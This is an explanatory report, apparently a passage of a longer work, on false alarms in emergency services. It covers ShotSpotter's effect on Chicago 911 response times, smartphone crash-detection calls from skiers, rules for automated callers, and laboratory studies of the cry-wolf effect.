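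Comparing alerts with 911 calls about gunfire is more useful, because officers who respond to a call may also find nothing. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that alerts in Kansas City were 15 percent more likely than 911 calls to be classified as unfounded. In Chicago, about 2.2 percent of alerts led to an arrest, compared with 3.5 percent of gun-related 911 calls before the city installed the system. Alerts therefore seem somewhat less productive than calls, though not worthless. Part of the gap may come from real shots that hit nobody, which residents are less likely to report.

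### What happened to other callers in Chicago

Gunshot alerts can delay responses to other emergencies even if they are all real. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured this delay using Chicago's rollout of gunshot detectors. Twelve police districts received them at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, and the other ten never did.

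The study compares the change in response times in each district after ShotSpotter arrived with the change over the same period in districts without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between districts and changes that affected the whole city. It assumes that, without ShotSpotter, response times would have followed the same trend in every district. In the year before ShotSpotter arrived, the trends showed little sign of diverging.

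The data cover about 3.6 million top-priority 911 calls from 2016 to 2022, and exclude the alerts themselves.

| Top-priority 911 calls | Average | Change after ShotSpotter arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Time from call to dispatch | 4 min 42 s | 64 seconds longer (23%) |
| Time from call to arrival | 12 min 51 s | 103 seconds longer (13%) |
| Calls that led to an arrest | 2.5% | 0.23 percentage points lower (9%) |

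In the version published online by the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) report delays of 22 and 13 percent and 9 percent fewer arrests for calls unrelated to gunfire.

Several patterns suggest that the alerts caused the delays:

- Between 7am and 3pm, when alerts were least common, arrival times barely changed. Between 3pm and 11pm, officers arrived nearly three minutes later.
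- On days with fewer officers than usual, dispatch took 27 percent longer. On better-staffed days it took 14 percent longer.
- Each extra alert in a district on a given day came with an average delay of 6 seconds in dispatch and 8 seconds in arrival.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. Officers spent 75 hours a day on alerts, only about half a percent of all officer hours in the 12 districts. But many of the officers in that total may not have been available to answer calls, and alerts came in bunches, mostly at night.

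A small amount of extra work can also cause long delays if patrol cars are already busy. In the simplest queueing model, with one patrol car, the average wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the car is busy. If *u* rises from 80 to 84 percent, the wait grows by about 31 percent. The same proportional increase in work, from 40 to 42 percent, lengthens the wait by only about 9 percent.

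Even so, the alerts may not account for the whole delay. An equipped district had about six alerts a day, and at 6 seconds each they would account for about 36 seconds of the 64-second delay. The rest could come from the way queues build up or from something else that changed in those districts.

The most likely alternative explanation for the delays is a set of new data centres that used software to predict where crime would occur. They opened in the same districts, on average about 73 days before ShotSpotter arrived. When Topper and Ferrazares accounted for these centres, the estimated delays got slightly longer, so the centres probably don't explain them. The results were less certain when the researchers left out the ten districts that never had ShotSpotter.

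### The missing arrival times

Officers recorded no arrival time for about 45 percent of the top-priority calls in the study, which could distort the arrival result if those calls differed from the rest. The share of missing times rose by almost 4 percentage points after ShotSpotter came into use, mainly when fewer officers were on duty. If the officers who forgot to report were the ones in a hurry, the true delay may have been longer than 103 seconds.

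The dispatch result doesn't have this problem, because the 911 centre recorded every dispatch time. Dispatch slowed by about the same amount for calls with and without a recorded arrival time. The safest conclusion is that callers waited about a minute longer for dispatchers to find a free officer, and probably longer still for that officer to arrive.

Chicago's records of when officers arrive have improved only slowly. Officers recorded their arrival for 49.0 percent of dispatched 911 calls in 2022 and 59.6 percent in 2025, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026).

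### Who waited

The delays affected people in the districts that had the microphones, on Chicago's South and West Sides. Topper and Ferrazares found no clear delay in neighbouring districts, because dispatchers rarely send officers across district lines.

The study's totals imply that the 12 districts had roughly 770 top-priority calls a day. An extra 103 seconds on each call adds up to about 22 more hours of waiting a day. The 9 percent fall in arrests means one or two fewer arrests a day, about as many as the alerts produced (2.2 percent of 70 alerts). Some arrests after alerts would have happened anyway, because someone had also called 911.

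The delays may have harmed some callers. Police arrived 69 seconds later when callers requested emergency medical help. Chicago paramedics are supposed to wait for police if a scene may be dangerous, so a late patrol car can hold up treatment. The study did not measure whether more patients died.

Burglar alarms shift police from poorer areas to richer ones, whereas ShotSpotter helps and harms different people in the same neighbourhoods. A shooting victim whom nobody called about may get help sooner, while a woman reporting a beating two streets away waits longer. Her wait isn't a monetary cost, so it doesn't appear in the police budget or the ShotSpotter contract.

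According to the study, Chicago would have needed about 36 percent more officers in those districts to offset the arrival delay. That rough estimate assumes that each additional officer reduces the delay by the same amount. It also suggests that a city could avoid some of the harm by giving alerts a lower priority when few officers are free.

### Does it get police to gunfire faster?

Police usually reach gunfire sooner after an alert than after a 911 call, but estimates of the time saved vary widely. The largest estimates come from police records. South Side Weekly reports that, based on arrival times logged by Chicago officers, police responded to alerts more than two minutes faster than to 911 calls between 2018 and April 2024. A study that used GPS data from patrol cars found a difference of only about ten seconds for shots-fired calls and nonfatal shootings.

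New York's police do not compare their response times to gunshot alerts and to 911 calls about gunfire, so the auditors did. They first compared alerts with the city's published times for all critical 911 calls, including robberies and burglaries, and found that police responded to alerts about five minutes faster. The difference fell to 1 minute 38 seconds when they compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor shots. The department replied that callers often hesitate before phoning, so the real saving is larger. That is a fair point, because the response time for a 911 call starts only when someone calls.

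SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* lists studies in the company's favour. In one, led by Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, alerts in Kansas City arrived on average 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same shooting. In another, a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, notifications of gunfire more than doubled, and the median response time, previously around five minutes, fell by about 1.2 minutes more than in the rest of the city.

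Alerts also help officers find the scene. In Chicago, patrol cars stopped more often and closer to the reported gunfire after an alert than after a 911 call, according to the Office of Justice Programs. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) notes that Piza's Chicago research also found that police recovered more guns.

These findings are compatible with the delays that Topper and Ferrazares found, because police can reach gunfire sooner while taking longer to reach other calls. It is harder to tell whether reaching gunfire sooner makes people safer.

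Piza's studies found that ShotSpotter did not reduce gun violence or help solve more shootings in either city they covered, according to Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire but doesn’t reduce crime*. Topper and Ferrazares also found no clear change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victims.

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab. It compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without ShotSpotter, and estimated that victims were about 4 percentage points less likely to die where the system was in use. That would be about 85 lives a year, based on 2,124 shootings in 2023. A benefit of that size would probably justify the system even with the delays. But the Crime Lab estimated only about a three in four chance that the system saves that many lives, and it published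 the estimate in a newspaper opinion article. Chicago also never used the alerts to dispatch paramedics, so any lives saved must have depended on police arriving first.

*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compares areas of Detroit that got the system in March 2021 with areas that got it in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls rose by 322 percent, and other top-priority calls fell by 10.4 percent. Police travel times did not change significantly, but they exclude the wait for a free officer, so the study doesn't rule out delays like Chicago's. Violent crime fell by 6.5 percent and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5 percent, but the evidence for both changes was weak.

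### Switching the system off

Chicago turned off ShotSpotter on 23 September 2024, which gave researchers a second natural experiment. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, led by the sociologist Rob Vargas, compared response times to top-priority calls that weren't about gunshots in police beats, the small areas that officers patrol.

In beats that lost the system, police arrived 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Elsewhere, they arrived about 2 minutes faster. The difference between the two groups, roughly 2 minutes, is a better estimate of the shutdown's effect than the 4.2 minutes that WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, led its report with.

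| Comparison | Beats or districts with ShotSpotter | Those without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System switched on, 2017–2018 (Topper and Ferrazares) | not given | not given | 1.7 minutes slower |
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes faster | 2.0 minutes faster | 2.2 minutes faster |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster | 1.26 minutes faster |

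SoundThinking and City Journal objected that the six-month comparison sets spring and summer against autumn and winter. Chicago has fewer emergency calls in cold weather, and the drop is probably larger in high-crime areas, where the microphones were. SoundThinking also pointed out that most of the relative improvement appeared in December, more than two months after the shutdown. If the alerts had been tying up officers, response times should have improved sooner.

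The nine-month comparison avoids the seasonal problem because it uses the same months in both years. In that comparison, former ShotSpotter areas still improved by 1.26 minutes more than the others. SoundThinking argued that comparing the winter after the shutdown with the previous winter would show almost no effect, but did not publish that figure. Neither side gave a margin of error.

City Journal raised the more serious problem that crime was falling across the country at the same time. Murders had fallen by nearly half in four years, both in Chicago and nationally. If crime fell most where it had been highest, officers in those areas would have had more time to answer calls anyway. The improved recording of arrival times could also have changed the averages.

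SoundThinking complained that the analysis left out gunshot calls. Leaving them out makes sense to test whether alerts delayed other callers, but it means the comparison can't show whether police now reach shootings more slowly. Vargas told WTTW News (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026) that the city's data did not always separate alerts from 911 calls about gunfire, so he couldn't compare the two.

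City Journal also doubted that alerts could matter much, because police received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls. This is a reasonable objection to claims of a large effect, but a few percent more work can still cause a noticeable delay, as the queueing example shows.

The shutdown data are weaker evidence than the earlier study, but they suggest the same effect. Relative to the rest of the city, response times rose when the alerts began and fell after they stopped. The shutdown probably helped other callers, but nobody has measured the size of the benefit well.

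### Why cities kept or dropped it

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended the contract because he considered the system unreliable and thought it led to overpolicing in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. He also blamed it for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot while responding to an alert in 2021. Reporters found that the system regularly missed shootings in the areas it covered (Type Investigations, 2024).

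A majority of the Chicago City Council wanted to keep ShotSpotter. Members from the most violent districts cited faster responses and shootings that nobody reported to 911, according to WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024). Response times for other calls had little influence on either side. When Vargas published his results in 2026, Peter Chico, a council member and former police officer, said they would not change his mind. In six of the eight beats in his ward, police had reached callers an average of 8.5 minutes sooner.

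Lawsuits over the alerts added to Chicago's costs. The city agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a case that accused officers of using alerts as a pretext to stop and search people. It will pay another $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with a murder in 2020 based on an alert.

New York's police wanted to renew their contract and told the auditors that losing the system could endanger officers and the public. The comptroller sent the renewal back in February 2025 for procedural reasons, including an extra one-year option that the city's rules did not allow. The low rate of confirmed shootings did not affect that decision, because the comptroller can only check whether a contract followed the rules.

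Other cities have narrowly kept the system or put off deciding. Detroit's council voted 5 to 4 in June 2026 to renew its contract, despite objections to the $2.1 million cost and to privacy risks (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the microphones were still running in August, after the contract had expired, while the city held new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026).

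Police have not come to ignore gunshot alerts as they did burglar alarms, even though officers confirm only about one in ten. Their departments' rules require a fast response, and someone could die if police miss a shooting. The people who decide whether to respond are also not the ones who lose most from a wasted trip. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* advises cities to check whether they have enough staff to answer the extra alerts before they buy a detection system.

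Chicago may soon have the system, or a competing one, again. In November 2026, its voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection in a referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

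Chicago had asked bidders for a system that covers the whole city and reports incidents within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy. If the new contract defines accuracy the way New York's does, the vendor could meet that target no matter how many of its alerts were false.

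## Automated crash calls to 911: call counts and rules

Phones now call 911 when they detect a car crash, and these calls arrive on the same lines as calls from people. No 911 centre ordered them, whereas cities choose to buy gunshot alerts. Police had a similar problem fifty years ago, when burglar alarms began phoning them with a recorded message.

### Tape dialers

Time's *The Rising Wages of Fear*, an article from around the early 1970s, describes these automatic dialers, which homeowners switched on before going out. If a burglar opened a door or window, the device dialed the police and played a taped request for help. Too many of the calls were false, and Los Angeles and Philadelphia banned the dialers after police complained that the devices were ineffective.

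A 1969 law, reprinted in the Minnesota Code's *Alarm Transmission Telephone Device; Rules* (2007), required written permission from a sheriff, police chief or fire chief for an alarm device to ring that official's number. Ontario, California, adopted a stricter rule in 1971. Its code chapter *Use of Automatic Dialing and Taped Message Burglar and Fire Alarm Systems* barred dialers from ringing any city line and required them to call a live answering service, such as a private alarm centre. The Bellingham Municipal Code sets a penalty of $500 per occurrence, plus $500 for each day a banned dialer keeps working after the city gives notice.

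By 1984, the National Institute of Justice's technical standard *Telephone Dialers with Taped Voice Messages* assumed that the dialers would call an answering service or a private phone.

The bans put monitoring companies between alarms and the police. Morgan Hertel, a former president of TMA, wrote in its magazine in 2023 that dialers and direct lines had become so burdensome that cities across the United States required alarms to go to private centres. Staff there could check a signal before asking for police. Alarm users, rather than taxpayers, then paid for the checking through their monitoring fees, and cities did not have to prove that any particular alarm was false.

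Hertel says most centres now resolve more than 90 percent of burglar signals without calling police. At least 94 percent of the alarms that do reach police are false, so fewer than 1 percent of signals come from real burglaries.

Hertel calls watches and other connected devices that contact 911 directly "the new tape dialers". The comparison is fair, though his members would gain if those devices had to go through a monitoring centre.

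### How a phone reports a crash

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022 on the iPhone 14 and that year's watches, and it is on by default. An accelerometer and gyroscope register a violent stop. The software also uses GPS, a barometer and a microphone that picks up loud sounds. According to MacRumors' *Apple Executives Offer Closer Look at iPhone 14's Crash Detection* (2022), it also checks how quickly the nearby Wi-Fi routers change, because they change as a vehicle moves.

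At launch, the phone showed an alert for 10 seconds. If the owner did nothing, it began a 10-second countdown with loud whoops and strong vibration, and then called 911. The operator heard a recording that the phone's owner "was in a severe car crash and is not responding to their phone", along with coordinates. The recording repeated every five seconds.

An automated crash call is more useful than a call from a tape dialer in some ways. Apple says the message plays more quietly after the first time so that someone in the car can talk to the operator. The operator also gets a search radius around the coordinates. But the recording presents the crash as a fact when it has only been inferred from sensor readings.

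The countdown works only if the owner notices it. Roller coasters set the feature off soon after launch, and skiing did too once the season began. The sensors can register a skier's fall as a collision, and the skier may miss the countdown because the phone is often deep inside a padded jacket.

### What dispatchers counted

The Colorado Sun collected figures from several mountain counties in December 2022. The table adds counts from other outlets. Some counts include falls detected by Apple Watches as well as crashes detected by phones.

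| Place | Period | Automated calls | Real emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | One weekend, December 2022 | 71 | None |
| Summit County, Colorado | 13 to 22 January 2023 | 185 | Not given |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | December 2022 | 15 to 20 a day | None from the ski slopes |
| Vail, Colorado | December 2022 | About 20 a day | One car crash, reported by two phones |
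| Grand County, Colorado | December 2022 | 20 to 30 a day | Not given |
| Summit County, Utah | Busy ski season | 20 to 25 a day | Some injured skiers |
| Cook County, Minnesota | From 1 December 2022 | 155 | None |

Trina Dummer, who ran Colorado's Summit County 911 Center, told the Sun, "I don't think we've ever had an actual emergency event." If a skier didn't answer a return call, a deputy asked ski patrollers to check the location.

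The sheriff in Cook County told Fox Business that the 155 calls had taken nearly 30 hours of staff time (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*). One dispatcher works there at a time and also looks after the jail's inmates. The calls took about 12 minutes each, close to the 11 minutes that Blackstone and colleagues give for a burglar alarm call. At the same rate, Pitkin County's calls would take three to four hours a day. Pitkin County usually has one or two operators on duty, and they sometimes put people with emergencies on hold to answer automated calls from skiers' phones.

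Some published counts are unreliable. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* reports that dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received 300 or more accidental calls in one weekend, but EMS1 gave the same figure as the total for several weeks.

### What the counts leave out

Car crashes don't happen on ski runs, so every car crash the feature reports there is false. The ski counts show how often it misfires in a place Apple did not design it for, but they are a poor guide to how often its reports from roads are correct.

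An automated crash call can be useful even when its message is wrong. In *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (KPCW, 2022), the dispatch supervisor in Utah's Summit County said that most alerts weren't for major crashes, but that in serious cases they helped her send ski patrol to an injured person. A strict count would still include an alert as a false alarm if it reported a car crash but led patrollers to someone with a broken leg.

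The larger omission is lives saved. Apple said in early 2023 that the feature had "already contributed to saving several lives", according to MacRumors. Brandon Wallace, the 911 director in Limestone County, Alabama, described alerts from remote roads where responders found someone dead or in critical condition. Crash alerts probably do the most good on such roads, because nobody else is around to call. In the Vail crash, the two people or a passing driver might well have called. To separate these cases, someone would have to match crash alerts with other 911 calls about the same crash, as New York's auditors did for gunshots.

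Counting only staff time, a small number of lives saved would justify a very large number of false calls. Suppose, with invented prices, that a dispatcher's time costs $50 an hour, so a 12-minute call costs $10. If saving a life is worth $10 million, one life saved in every million calls would cover the staff time. But false calls can also keep other callers on hold, and someone could die waiting. In a county with one dispatcher, that risk is more serious than the cost of staff time.

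Some of the false calls would have come without Crash Detection. Older iPhones called 911 when the owner held down two buttons, and skiers did this by accident while trying to change the volume in their helmets. According to The Durango Herald, the emergency centre in Durango, Colorado, saw misdials and hang-ups rise 25 percent in a month, but it doesn't sort calls by source, so nobody there knows how many came from devices.

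### Apple's changes and the later counts

Apple adjusted the feature in iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2 in late 2022 to reduce false calls. That December, Summit County's sheriff told the Sun his numbers hadn't changed. The county received more than 500 automatic notifications in January 2023, according to 9News' *911 call center inundated with calls from skiers' Apple devices*, though some owners may not have installed the update. Apple sent four employees to spend a day in the dispatch centre and promised further changes.

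Apple later lengthened the second countdown from 10 seconds to 30. An owner now has 40 seconds to stop a call instead of 20, but an unconscious driver waits 20 seconds longer for help.

Later counts mix crash alerts with other accidental calls, so they can't show how well the changes worked. In Green Lake County, Wisconsin, accidental 911 calls rose from about 30 a month to nearly 150 in February 2023, then fell by about 70 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to Daily Dodge's *GLCSO Accidental 911 Calls Decrease*. The county's chief deputy credited the drop to improvements in the phones. He had seen riding lawnmowers and folding chairs with cup holders set off phones.

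Accidental calls remained common elsewhere. Limestone County, Alabama, had 691 in March 2025, and over a year they made up about 24 percent of its 911 calls, according to Government Technology's *Children, Smartwatches Cause Most Accidental 911 Calls in Alabama*. In neighbouring Morgan County, the most common cause was a child pressing the power button on a parent's phone. Crash Detection may therefore cause a small share of accidental calls away from the ski slopes.

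Emergency button shortcuts on phones can cause as much trouble as crash sensors. The 911 centre in McLean County, Illinois, received 415 hang-up calls in the first three weeks of June 2023, and its director blamed an Android update that had switched on an emergency shortcut, according to WGLT's *Emergency dispatchers suspect Android update is to blame* (2023). British police chiefs blamed the same shortcut that month for record numbers of 999 calls. A crash alert comes with a message, but after a silent call the operator has to work out whether a child was playing with the phone or someone is in danger and can't speak.

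### Cars that call for help

Some crash services have a person check on a crash before calling 911. General Motors' OnStar connects a crashed car to an adviser, who talks to the people inside and calls 911 if they need help or don't answer. The adviser does the job of a monitoring company, and the driver or carmaker pays for the service.

Since 2018 the European Union has required new car models to carry eCall, which dials the emergency number 112 after a severe crash. It sends the car's location and opens a voice line to the cabin, so a public operator checks the call without an adviser screening it first. Crash sensors in the car, such as those that fire the airbags, trigger the call. That should produce fewer false crash reports than phones do, since phones can mistake skiing for a crash.

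American practice may be moving the same way. NBC Washington reports that some cars' computers now send crash notices directly to 911 centres through Sirius XM, the radio company.

Apple's feature costs the owner nothing extra and has no adviser. Its only check before calling 911 is a countdown, which is cheap and works well for a driver who has dropped a phone. If the owner is unhurt but can't hear the phone, the countdown fails and a public employee has to check whether help is needed.

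### Who paid

The 911 centres spent staff time on the calls, deputies and ski patrollers spent time looking for unhurt skiers, and other callers had to wait. Apple paid for the software changes and the visit. It also gave 911 centres training materials and webinars, according to Entrepreneur. The officials who spoke to the Sun and Fox Business complained about the burden but did not mention billing Apple or a skier.

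April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association, the professional body for 911 staff, told Fox Business, "It's on the device owner to be accountable for what the device does." She advised people to turn off crash detection before skiing.

Calabresi's test puts the cost on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply, which makes Apple a better candidate than the skier. Each skier would have to change a setting before the first run and change it back before driving home, and anyone who forgot to change it back would be on a mountain road in winter without automatic crash calls. Apple can change the software once for everybody. Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, suggested that the phone should cancel the call if it senses that the person is up and moving again.

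Billing owners would also be awkward. A city with an alarm ordinance has a permit, an address and a running count for each alarm, but a ski county has only a phone number, which may belong to a visitor who will soon leave. A fine large enough to notice would also lead some people to turn the feature off permanently, which would prevent some real alerts.

### Why 911 centres keep answering

Police in Spokane could ignore a burglar alarm if its owner hadn't paid, because the alarm mainly protected goods in a closed shop. Dispatchers can't easily treat crash calls that way. They answer 911 calls in the order they arrive and learn that a call is automated only after picking it up. If they call back and get no answer, they can't tell a skier with a buried phone from an unconscious driver.

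Many centres follow up every call. The Oregon Department of Emergency Management says that accidental 911 calls in the state rose by 40 percent in a year, and that an officer has to find the caller if nobody answers the return call. French emergency services also have to go out when a skier doesn't respond, according to The Connexion's *iPhone raises alert as confuses skiing with accidents in France*.

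Grand County's dispatchers, by contrast, often decided from the call itself that there was no emergency, and didn't ring back unless something else pointed to trouble. The county reported more calls a day than the other Colorado counties the Sun surveyed, so the volume may have forced this policy. The sheriff said the calls hadn't affected dispatch operations. Few centres could check whether such a policy missed anyone who needed help, because a call that nobody returns stays unconfirmed.

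Dummer worried that the large number of calls would desensitize her dispatchers, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The call counts can't confirm or rule this out because they don't include how quickly or carefully staff handled each alert as the season went on.

### Rules for machines that call 911

Several American rules on automated callers date from the era of burglar alarms, and some seem to cover phones as well. The Alabama 911 Board's *Section 11-98-10*, a law passed in 1998, bars anyone from connecting a device to a landline or mobile network if it dials 911 "without human initiation" and plays a recorded message. Read literally, the ban covers an iPhone with Crash Detection switched on. Yet Limestone County, Alabama, upgraded its 911 system to receive crash alerts, and Wallace calls the alerts a game changer.

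Illinois has a narrower rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Electronic Communication Devices* bars automatic devices from dialing 911 unless they allow two-way communication. An iPhone probably complies, since the operator can talk to anyone near it. The rule addresses the tape dialer's worst fault without banning all automatic calls. The D.C. Council's *Prohibition of prerecorded transmittals* sets a fine of up to $100 for sending a recorded emergency message to police or fire crews, but exempts devices jointly approved by the fire department and the city's agency for older residents.

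On 15 September 2022, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) objected to a new service that would report ADT burglar alarms by texting 911. Its notice to 911 centres, *Intrado/ADT Alarm Notifications* (2022), called this "a misuse of 9-1-1" that would add to their workload. The state had introduced texting to 911 for people who are deaf, can't speak, or would be in danger if someone heard them.

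The notice relied on a state standard that bars alarm companies, and any other entity that isn't a public safety agency, from programming equipment to dial 911 automatically. Apple, which isn't a public safety agency, released the iPhone 14 the next day, but the notice doesn't mention phones. The burglar alarm company may have got the warning because a 911 centre can refuse its texts without much risk to anyone's life.

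The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (47 U.S.C. 227) forbids automated or artificial-voice calls to 911 and other emergency lines, except for emergency purposes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. SDM's *TCPA Hurts Monitoring Companies More Than it Helps Prevent Robocalls* (2019) outlines the act's better-known limits on telemarketing and recorded voices.

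The emergency-purpose exception therefore covers an AI agent that phones 911 about a real fire, but not the AI-voiced hoax calls described in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026). The exception probably also covers a phone that calls after wrongly detecting a crash, because it depends on the purpose of the call. If so, the law punishes hoax callers but does nothing to make manufacturers reduce mistaken calls.

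### Software that answers the alarm companies

911 centres have also begun to automate their side of the call. In 2024 RapidSOS, which sells them software, launched an AI product that answers calls from monitoring companies, which usually come in on a ten-digit non-emergency line. The AI asks questions the centre has chosen and passes the answers to a dispatcher, who decides whether to send anyone. RapidSOS says alarm calls make up 20 to 30 percent of a centre's call volume, according to Urgent Communications' *RapidSOS launches AI-powered Alarm Call Automation solution for 911 centers*.

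This kind of software can save only part of the cost of a false burglar alarm. Dispatchers account for only about a fifth of the staff time that Blackstone and colleagues count for a typical response, and the software doesn't remove all of that work, because a person still reads the answers and decides. The centre also pays for the software, so taxpayers still cover the cost of taking the alarm company's call.

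For 15 days in October 2024, Jeffcom, a Colorado 911 centre, switched off the bot that handles administrative calls while it looked into a system fault, and daily administrative calls rose by 14 percent (Jeffcom, 2024). If that compares days with and without the bot, the bot had been sparing staff about one such call in eight. Not all of those were alarm calls.

Other centres use software to handle calls from the public. In Morgan County, Alabama, anyone who hangs up before reaching a dispatcher gets a text asking whether they meant to call, and can reply "N" if there is no emergency. Staff call back only if the person doesn't reply. This works for a parent whose child has the phone, but a skier who didn't feel the phone vibrate won't notice a text either.

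New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls about car crashes. The system takes a call only if every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already known to the 911 centre, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). If the caller is reporting something else, the software passes the call to a person. Repeat calls about one crash take up call-takers just as false alarms do, even though the crash is real.

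## Experiments on whether false alarms wear down trust

Psychologists have tested for the cry-wolf effect in laboratories for decades, and a few researchers have looked for it among air traffic controllers and people under tornado warnings. In the laboratory, false alarms reliably make people respond less, at least when they can't check whether an alarm is real. Results from outside the laboratory conflict.

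### Threats that were cancelled

Much of this research goes back to the psychologist Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which people expected an electric shock. In one version, three warnings came before the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so right after the first warning.

Breznitz called the credibility a warning system loses when a threat is cancelled the "false alarm effect". The experiments treated fear and protective behaviour separately. This distinction matters for emergency services because a dispatcher who no longer believes an alarm may still send a car if the rules require it. Mackie (2013) writes in *Warning Fatigue* that Breznitz thought belief in a warning depends on the ratio of recent true alarms to recent false ones. If so, trust should recover after a few real alarms,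 but police rarely get several real burglar alarms close together.

### Answering as often as the alarm is right

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured how often 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted their computer tasks. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms, a habit called probability matching. The other 10 percent answered all of the alarms or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later published the result in a journal as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

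Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove real, is almost never the best policy, though it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are real and nobody can tell which. Someone who answers 30 at random will, on average, catch 9 real ones and correctly ignore 49 false ones, which makes 58 correct decisions. Ignoring every alarm gives 70. If missing a real event is much worse than responding to a false alarm, it is best to answer all 100.

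### What changes when people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the most informative laboratory work, four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant. As each container passed a control station, a light turned green or red, and they had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it go. Meanwhile they did mental arithmetic, which also earned points.

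Every group had the same detector, which caught 80 percent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The groups differed only in the share of containers that were bad, which was about 5 percent in one group and about 82 percent in another. As a result, about 10 percent of alarms were real in the first group and about 90 percent in the second.

In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was real. When 10 percent of alarms were real, they ended up answering about 16 percent of all alarms. When 70 or 90 percent were real, they answered nearly all. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were real, 16 ignored at least nine in ten alarms, 16 answered some and 3 answered practically all.

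Each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so when fewer than half the alarms were real, ignoring them all earned the most points. Most of the students who kept answering therefore trusted the alarm more than the odds justified. The experiment found a cry-wolf effect, but it did not find that people came to ignore alarms irrationally.

The other three experiments let students look up whether an alarm was true before they decided.

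| Experiment | Students | Checking an alarm | Main response when one alarm in ten was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | Possible, but with an extra task to do | Ignored it |

In the second experiment, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Students checked almost every alarm even when 90 percent were false, and they got 98 percent of those decisions right. When 70 percent of alarms were real, they got only 82 percent right, because they often trusted the alarm without checking it. They were more willing to risk a wasted response than a missed event, although both errors counted equally in the scoring.

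Students completed about 61 arithmetic problems when they could check alarms and half or fewer were real, compared with 75 when they could not check. Making the check slower barely changed their behaviour, but giving them a third task did. The group with the fewest real alarms then left most alarms unanswered, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90 percent of them, but students still mostly checked when 30 or 50 percent of alarms were real.

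A police department's situation is closest to that of the fourth experiment. The department is usually busy, and it checks a burglar alarm by sending officers, which is also how it responds to one. When Salt Lake City police took 40 minutes to reach an alarm, they may simply have been putting off a time-consuming check until officers were free.

### False alarms compared with misses

A monitor can cut its false alarms by ignoring weaker signals, but it will then miss more real events. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two kinds of error. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others had an automated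 voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms (it caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts) or prone to misses (it caught only 8 failures but gave no false alerts).

Students with the perfect alert responded to a failure in 0.41 seconds on average, and those with the miss-prone alert took 0.37 seconds when it sounded. Students with the alert prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no alert.

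The delay came from double-checking. The students still accepted 93 percent of the true alerts, but also wrongly accepted about a third of the false ones. Their joystick work suffered even while the alert was silent. The alert never missed a failure, so silence meant that the gauge was fine, but they seem to have kept checking it anyway. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, similarly found that false alarms drew people's eyes towards the gauges.

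In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students' trust in a green light depended on how often green lights were wrong, not on the number of false alarms. Dixon's experiment is weak evidence that false alarms make people distrust a monitor's silence too, because its groups had only about eight people each.

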